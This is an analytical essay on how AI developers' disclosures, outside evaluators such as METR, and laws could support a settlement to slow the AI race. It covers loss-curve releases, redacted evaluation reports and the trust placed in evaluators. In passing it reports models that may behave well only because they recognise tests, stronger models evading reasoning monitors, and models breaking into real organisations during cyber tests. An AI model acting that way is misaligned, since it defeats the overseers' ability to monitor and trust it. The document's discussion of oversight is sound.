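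Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. The first is that scores are hard to compare. The second is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers made a related objection, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. His third is that the score doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining.

The last concerns the lowest score any model could reach. Some of the next tokens in any text are unpredictable, so the minimum is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If the minimum is 0.65, a fall from 0.73 to 0.69 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes less than a tenth. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring large advances in ability. Negotiators therefore could not tell whether a limit at 0.70 was cautious or reckless.

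### Anthropic's reply

thezvi called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, or at least to explain why perplexity was a bad measure. He also thought that American securities law might be stopping it. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and thezvi wrote that the company was in a quiet period until 14 December. It also had to worry about Section 11 of the Securities Act, under which investors can sue over important facts missing from the document a company files before it sells shares. If Anthropic had such a number, a plaintiff might ask why it wasn't there.

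The law did not stop Anthropic from publishing its loss curve. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, released it on 4 December, ten days before the date thezvi gave, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that he was "responding in kind". Legal caution may still have delayed the post or shaped its contents.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of the post, reports that Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. The two companies don't measure loss on a common scale, so Anthropic's far lower figures don't mean it is ahead of OpenAI.

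Kaplan also published scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests of finished models. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and the unreleased November model scored 186.3. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Axios' sources had said only that the unreleased models were "significantly" better. The scores quantify the improvement, though Anthropic did the measuring. Kaplan confirmed that the unreleased model with the lowest loss was the most capable one Anthropic used internally. Without that confirmation, the published results might have come from Anthropic's second-best model. The confirmation doesn't rule out a better model that was still in training.

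At about the same time, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many far less. California and New York use that number as a threshold in their frontier AI laws. Regulators needed to know this, and so did anyone planning to limit AI by capping the computing power used for each model. The disclosure may also have encouraged Anthropic's competitors, since a developer with fewer chips now has reason to think it could carry out one training run at the frontier.

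One disclosure led to others, roughly as Grossman and Milgrom would predict, although Kaplan said his motive was to reciprocate. Not every developer had followed by the time Anthropic published, and people online were still asking Google to do so.

### Why a limit would change what the number means

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. 机器之心 gives these scores for OpenAI's models:

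| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a much more capable model. Anthropic's data show the same problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Pachocki had conceded this weakness in general terms, and the figures show that it is significant.

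Developers could also make their perplexity scores look worse on purpose. They might change how a training run winds down, or add a second training objective, without weakening the finished model. Customers don't choose models by perplexity, so the developer would lose almost no sales. To understate its AECI score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

In Grossman and Milgrom's argument, the strong want to reveal their strength, but under a limit they want to hide it, because the developer closest to the limit has the most to gain from a bad score. OpenAI published its figures when no limit depended on them, so it had no such reason to make its models look weak. Figures published under an agreement would deserve more suspicion, which makes a settlement more difficult than it may seem.

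Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's larger base models also misbehaved less after training. The misalignment score was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four models, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

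Kaplan admits that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. OpenAI also has reason to worry about stronger base models, because they can do more without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. Kaplan replies that the monitors will improve too. Both companies want a limit, but each argues partly from experience with its own models, so they disagree about which stage of training to restrict.

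Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track how capable finished models are, how well they evade monitors, and how much they speed up AI research. Together, these four measures would be harder to game and would miss less than loss alone, but they would also give negotiators more to disagree about.

### Whether the disclosure helps a settlement

Outsiders can't check most of what OpenAI published, because they would need both the test data and the base models, and customers who use GPT-6.2 Astra get neither. Microsoft also used the test and got a plausible score, which makes it more believable that the test measures something real but doesn't confirm the 0.732 OpenAI reported for a model it hasn't released. Anthropic's figures have the same limitation. OpenAI and Anthropic both made claims rather than verified disclosures, though the claims are detailed and later releases could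 prove them wrong.

Securities law might make some claims more credible. Anthropic told prospective investors in October that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month. Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the company's calls for caution, believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. A large enough penalty for lying can make a claim credible without proof. But the same penalty gives lawyers a reason to keep statements short, and it protects investors, who would ask different questions than a rival would.

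The two leaders still can't use the published figures to rank themselves. OpenAI's November model has a score on OpenAI's code, and Anthropic's has one on different data. Anthropic has no AECI score for OpenAI's unreleased model. It scores GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, slightly below Fable 5.2, but it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Each company knows more about the other's progress than it did in October, but neither knows who is ahead, which is what *p* depends on.

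OpenAI had its own reasons to publish. It got credit for openness, showed investors and recruits that its models were improving quickly, and proposed its preferred measure as the industry standard. In terms of the bargaining example, it also chose to disclose when it was the one making the proposal, which is when disclosure benefits a leader most.

Even so, a ceiling would hurt OpenAI more than the common slower pace that Amodei proposed, because followers would have time to catch up. At its recent rate of improvement, OpenAI would reach a limit of 0.70 in about two and a half months. If Microsoft improved as fast from 0.819, it would need about nine months. If the safety milestone took a year, OpenAI's lead on this measure would be gone before anyone could go further. OpenAI could still pull ahead through reinforcement learning, and it hasn't promised to stop at 0.70 on its own. But a company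 that only wanted to protect its lead would probably have proposed something else, so the disclosure looks like a real contribution to a settlement as well as good publicity, though it required little of OpenAI.

A more useful next step would be to run the same test on both companies' unreleased models, using text that neither model was trained on. Neither company would want to send its model to the other, so a third party would have to run the test.

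## Outside evaluators who see what the public cannot

Before a third party can test two companies' unreleased models, both companies have to give it access, and someone has to decide what it may tell each of them. The evidence most likely to convince a rival is often also the most useful to it. A rival that doubts another company has doubled its pace might be convinced by seeing how that company trains its models, but it could then copy those methods.

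Arms control has the same problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping to an agreement, but not so much that they endanger the state. If no level of inspection does both, states keep arming even though all of them would prefer a limit. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for hidden weapons needed access to the government's most sensitive sites, and an enemy could use what they learned there to plan an attack. Iraq had some reason to worry, since American officials admitted in 1999 that American spies had worked under the cover of the UN inspections.

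In the bargaining example, the early agreement, at a share of 56, was worth 10 more to the leader than racing, but a leader that later learned it was strong could gain 14 by cheating. If the penalty for getting caught is 20, inspectors have to catch at least 70% of cheating to deter it, because 14 / 20 = 0.70.

Now suppose that an inspection good enough to catch all cheating would cost the leader 20, because the rival would learn so much from it, and that an inspection half as good would cost half as much. The leader won't give up more than the 10 it gains from the agreement, so it will accept only inspections that catch up to 50% of cheating. In general, if *K* is the penalty and *c* the cost to the leader of complete inspection, the detection rate *v* must satisfy

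14/*K* ≤ *v* ≤ 10/*c*.

It would have to be both at least 70% and at most 50%, so no inspection works. Raising the penalty to 28 would be just enough to solve the problem. Halving the cost of inspection would also solve it, and an independent evaluator might achieve that by seeing the evidence itself and giving the rival only its conclusions, though the rival would then have to trust the evaluator.

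### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The fullest test of this arrangement in 2026 was at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from using AI for the research, and whether anything was likely to slow that progress.

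Anthropic gave METR most of the data it requested. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length, the evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how much computing power Anthropic used for training, and data on how efficiently it used that power. They also saw staff numbers, internal surveys, and forecasts of a future model's results. They interviewed about 15 key employees and worked closely with the two METR considered best informed about measuring the acceleration of AI R&D.

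Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it thought too sensitive, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Still, a competitor would have learned far more from a week with the material the evaluators saw than from the published loss curves.

### What the evaluators found

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

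A narrower measurement supports that judgement. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on AECI, the company's index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers statistical uncertainty about the index. METR's range is wider at both ends because it also allows for the index being a poor measure of progress. For instance, the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

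Unreleased models raised the estimate, which had been 1.7 times in the technical report on Haiku 5.5, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, though the change is small given the width of the interval. They also kept improving quickly after Mythos, which made one explanation of the public data much less plausible. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Mythos and had otherwise continued at its old pace.

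The difference should matter to a rival, which can eventually make up the fixed lead from a single jump. But if the leader permanently improves 1.9 times as fast as before, it gains almost 11 months of progress each year on a rival that stays at the old pace.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies the recent internal models as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Even their index scores may not show everything a rival would want to know. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. But it did much better on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't try to give it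 many of the general skills that the index measures.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI now accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR understood that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

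The employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, they put their productivity with the best internal model at up to 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. They can also be partly right without the company moving 12 times as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would finish in

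0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time, and so work about twice as fast.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more. Its staff also disagreed about the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Even an evaluator with extraordinary access can be quite unsure what it has seen, and in that case the developer may not know either.

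### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and to say whether its findings depended on that material, which they did.

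Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers advance. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the danger that worried METR.

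McCandlish's defence is reasonable. If METR had discovered, for example, that one way of using AI agents had produced most of the gain, competitors would have tried it within weeks. But a company could also use competition as a pretext for removing something embarrassing, and a reader who can't see the evidence can't tell which reason applied. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

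The redactions matter most for the conclusion about bottlenecks. Outsiders can now check some of the work on the index, since Kaplan published scores for Anthropic's internal models a month later, but they can't check the bottleneck analysis, because Anthropic removed it. Yet a rival estimating its chance of winning a long race most needs to know whether the acceleration will continue.

Even the conclusions that Anthropic allowed to be made public are useful to competitors. Competitors learned that a leading company had roughly doubled its pace without accelerating the growth of its training compute, that AI assistance was probably the main cause, and that METR had found nothing likely to stop it soon. A company hesitating to reorganise its research around AI agents would find that encouraging. An evaluator can reduce the competitive harm of disclosure but can't eliminate it, because a conclusion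 convincing enough to affect a negotiation will often affect a rival's research plans too.

An evaluator could also judge the redactions and report whether each one protects a real secret. METR was in a position to do this in 2025, when Anthropic showed it both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But when METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

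### The public report and the private one

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company knew. In August, before METR finished its assessment, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. It was less sure of this than before because the models had begun to reach the top of its most concrete tests. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low", though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's analysis, also notes its reduced confidence.

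METR read the public report, a private version of it, and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL. Readers who had only the public report could not have discovered this.

Anthropic's statement may still have been true. METR's figure compares Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, whereas Anthropic was comparing its pace with what it would have been without AI. Suppose the company had doubled its pace, and AI accounted for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress 2.0 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. That is less than double, even on METR's later and higher estimates. A developer can therefore make an accurate comparison that leads readers to underestimate its strength, and a rival that checks only for false statements would miss this.

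A lower figure was also more reassuring in August, when Anthropic was writing mainly about risk. Investors might have welcomed a higher one in November, when the company was about to sell shares. The timing shows why a rival would want somebody else to do the measuring. It doesn't show that Anthropic manipulated either report, since the company had agreed to METR's assessment months before.

### Whether a rival would believe the evaluator

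A rival doesn't need to trust the evaluator completely. Return to the version of the example in which only the leader has seen its result, and suppose that an evaluator endorses every strong leader but would also endorse a weak one with probability *f*, whether by mistake or because the leader has misled it. After an endorsement, the chance that the leader is strong is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60*f*).

If *f* is one-third, this comes to two-thirds, and a rival making a single final offer does equally well with the safe offer of 70 or the low offer of 30. If the evaluator is any more reliable, the rival offers 70 to a leader with an endorsement and 30 to one without, and nobody races. An evaluator that would wrongly endorse one weak leader in four is therefore reliable enough to prevent a race. Without the evaluator, the chance of a race was 40%.

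If *f* is between one-third and two-thirds, some share still suits both sides, but the rival prefers to gamble that the endorsement is wrong. If *f* is above two-thirds, no share suits both sides.

An American AI company would probably put METR well inside the useful range. METR accepts no payment for this work, although its *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR objected, among other things, to the small sample and framing of a survey of Anthropic's staff. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, which suggests that evaluators don't automatically lose access when they criticise a company.

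The rival might still worry about honest mistakes. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes both a modest acceleration and a large one, so the rival could fully trust the report and still be unsure whether to concede more.

A foreign government would find it harder to trust METR, since an evaluator trusted by one side is usually less acceptable to the other. METR is an American organisation, its president testified to the US Senate in September, and it works with government bodies in the United States, Britain and the EU. Chinese officials would have little reason to consider it neutral, particularly if a favourable report on an American company led to demands for Chinese concessions. They might accept a team that included their own experts, but Anthropic would then be revealing its secrets to people who might pass them to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

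The evaluator also becomes a target for spies. If METR holds secrets from several developers, a thief may be able to steal them all by breaking into METR alone. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. But a developer deciding what to reveal has to consider the evaluator's security as well as its discretion, and a non-profit, even with about $71 million in recent funding commitments, will struggle to defend itself against a major intelligence service.

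### Who can end the access

Anthropic had invited METR in, and no law required the company to extend the assessment, answer further questions or repeat the exercise in 2027. A developer could therefore let evaluators in while their findings suited it and stop when they didn't.

Rivals would probably notice if a developer cut off an outside evaluator, because the evaluator can announce it. They may not notice when a developer decides not to publish a test result. But a developer may have a good reason to send evaluators away. Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations in August after its models had broken into real organisations during tests. A rival that treated every suspension as a sign of concealment would sometimes punish a company for being careful.

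The *embedded evaluators* that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would make it harder for a developer to choose when it is inspected. A team that visits for eleven weeks sees whatever exists in those weeks, but one that works there all year might see a training run before anyone knows whether it will succeed. The evaluator would then learn the result at about the same time as the developer, which could preserve some of the shared uncertainty that makes early agreements possible.

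McCandlish said that METR's assessment began before this promise and was separate from it, so the November report doesn't show that Anthropic has kept the promise. The new evaluators will also need contract terms that protect them, because longer access won't make them much more independent if the developer can delete their evidence and dismiss them at will. A contract could require the developer to give several months' notice before dismissing evaluators and to let them publish the reason.

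Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks. An embedded evaluator would learn, as employees do, which experiments had worked, and might later take a job at a competitor. A developer might accept that risk for two or three people, but is unlikely to accept it for a team large enough to check everything.

If an agreement applied only once a system passed some threshold, evaluators would also have to judge whether a system had passed it. Anthropic's scaling policy sets such a threshold at "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November report that the company had already crossed it, while McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. If a shared limit on development depended on a similar phrase, the signatories would need to decide in advance whose interpretation counted.

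### When only one developer opens its doors

METR's assessment showed how fast Anthropic was improving, but a negotiation depends on the leader's chances against its rivals. When METR included all developers' models in the comparison, the acceleration since October 2025 was 1.4 times instead of 1.9. That might mean Anthropic had accelerated more than its competitors, but they may also have had better unreleased models that the comparison left out, since Anthropic's were the only unreleased models METR had examined in this way.

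Letting an evaluator inspect just one developer can still be enough for an agreement. In the version of the example with two secrets, a rival whose own project had gone well would concede a share of at most 56, while a strong leader needed 70. If an evaluator convinces that rival that the leader is strong, the rival puts the leader's chance of winning at 0.7 and will concede up to 80. The leader still can't see the rival's project, but this remaining secret changes the odds too little to prevent an agreement. The leader still needs 70, so any share from 70 to 80 suits both.

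A developer that opens up first shows its rival how strong it is and perhaps how to catch up, but learns nothing about the rival in return. Leaders therefore have good reason to insist that everyone open up at the same time.

METR has already run one such exercise. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined the danger that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had removed information important to the report's conclusions. The contrast with November may be due to the subject, since a company can let an evaluator describe weaknesses in its controls without explaining how it improves its models.

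The same is true of METR's tests of the systems that companies use to monitor their agents. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring in March, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research in October. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Companies would want to fix these before describing them in detail, but a rival that learned about them would gain little in the race. A verified agreement on controlling AI agents should therefore be easier to reach than one on the speed of research.

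### What the law lets outsiders see

Legal duties could stop a developer from withdrawing its cooperation when results are uncomfortable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. But developers write the summaries themselves, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so rivals don't see them. The law requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any.

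By McCandlish's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fell below the law's threshold for frontier models, 10²⁶ training operations. If his figure includes the later stages of training, which the law also counts, those models were outside the definition even though they were among the most capable in the world. An unreleased model trained with as little computation would be outside it too. The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while in the bargaining example, with a prize worth $1 trillion, a penalty large enough to deter cheating was $140 billion.

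European rules go further on outside testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent external evaluators for models that pose the greatest risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, so it should cover many models that California's law misses. The Act also allowed the European Commission to begin enforcing these duties with fines in August 2026.

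However, the European duties mainly concern models that a company offers in the EU. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research has less to report, and the reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to competitors. A government office could use what it learns to help companies reach a settlement, for instance by acting as the trusted mediator in the bargaining example. But a confidential file in Brussels or Sacramento would reassure a Chinese negotiator no more than METR would.

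The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the advantage of including several competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that disliked its auditor's questions could leave. An auditor that only checked whether a company followed its own procedures would also tell rivals little about how strong its models were. For the accord to help with a settlement, the six companies would have to let their auditors run the same tests on unreleased models and share the results with one another.
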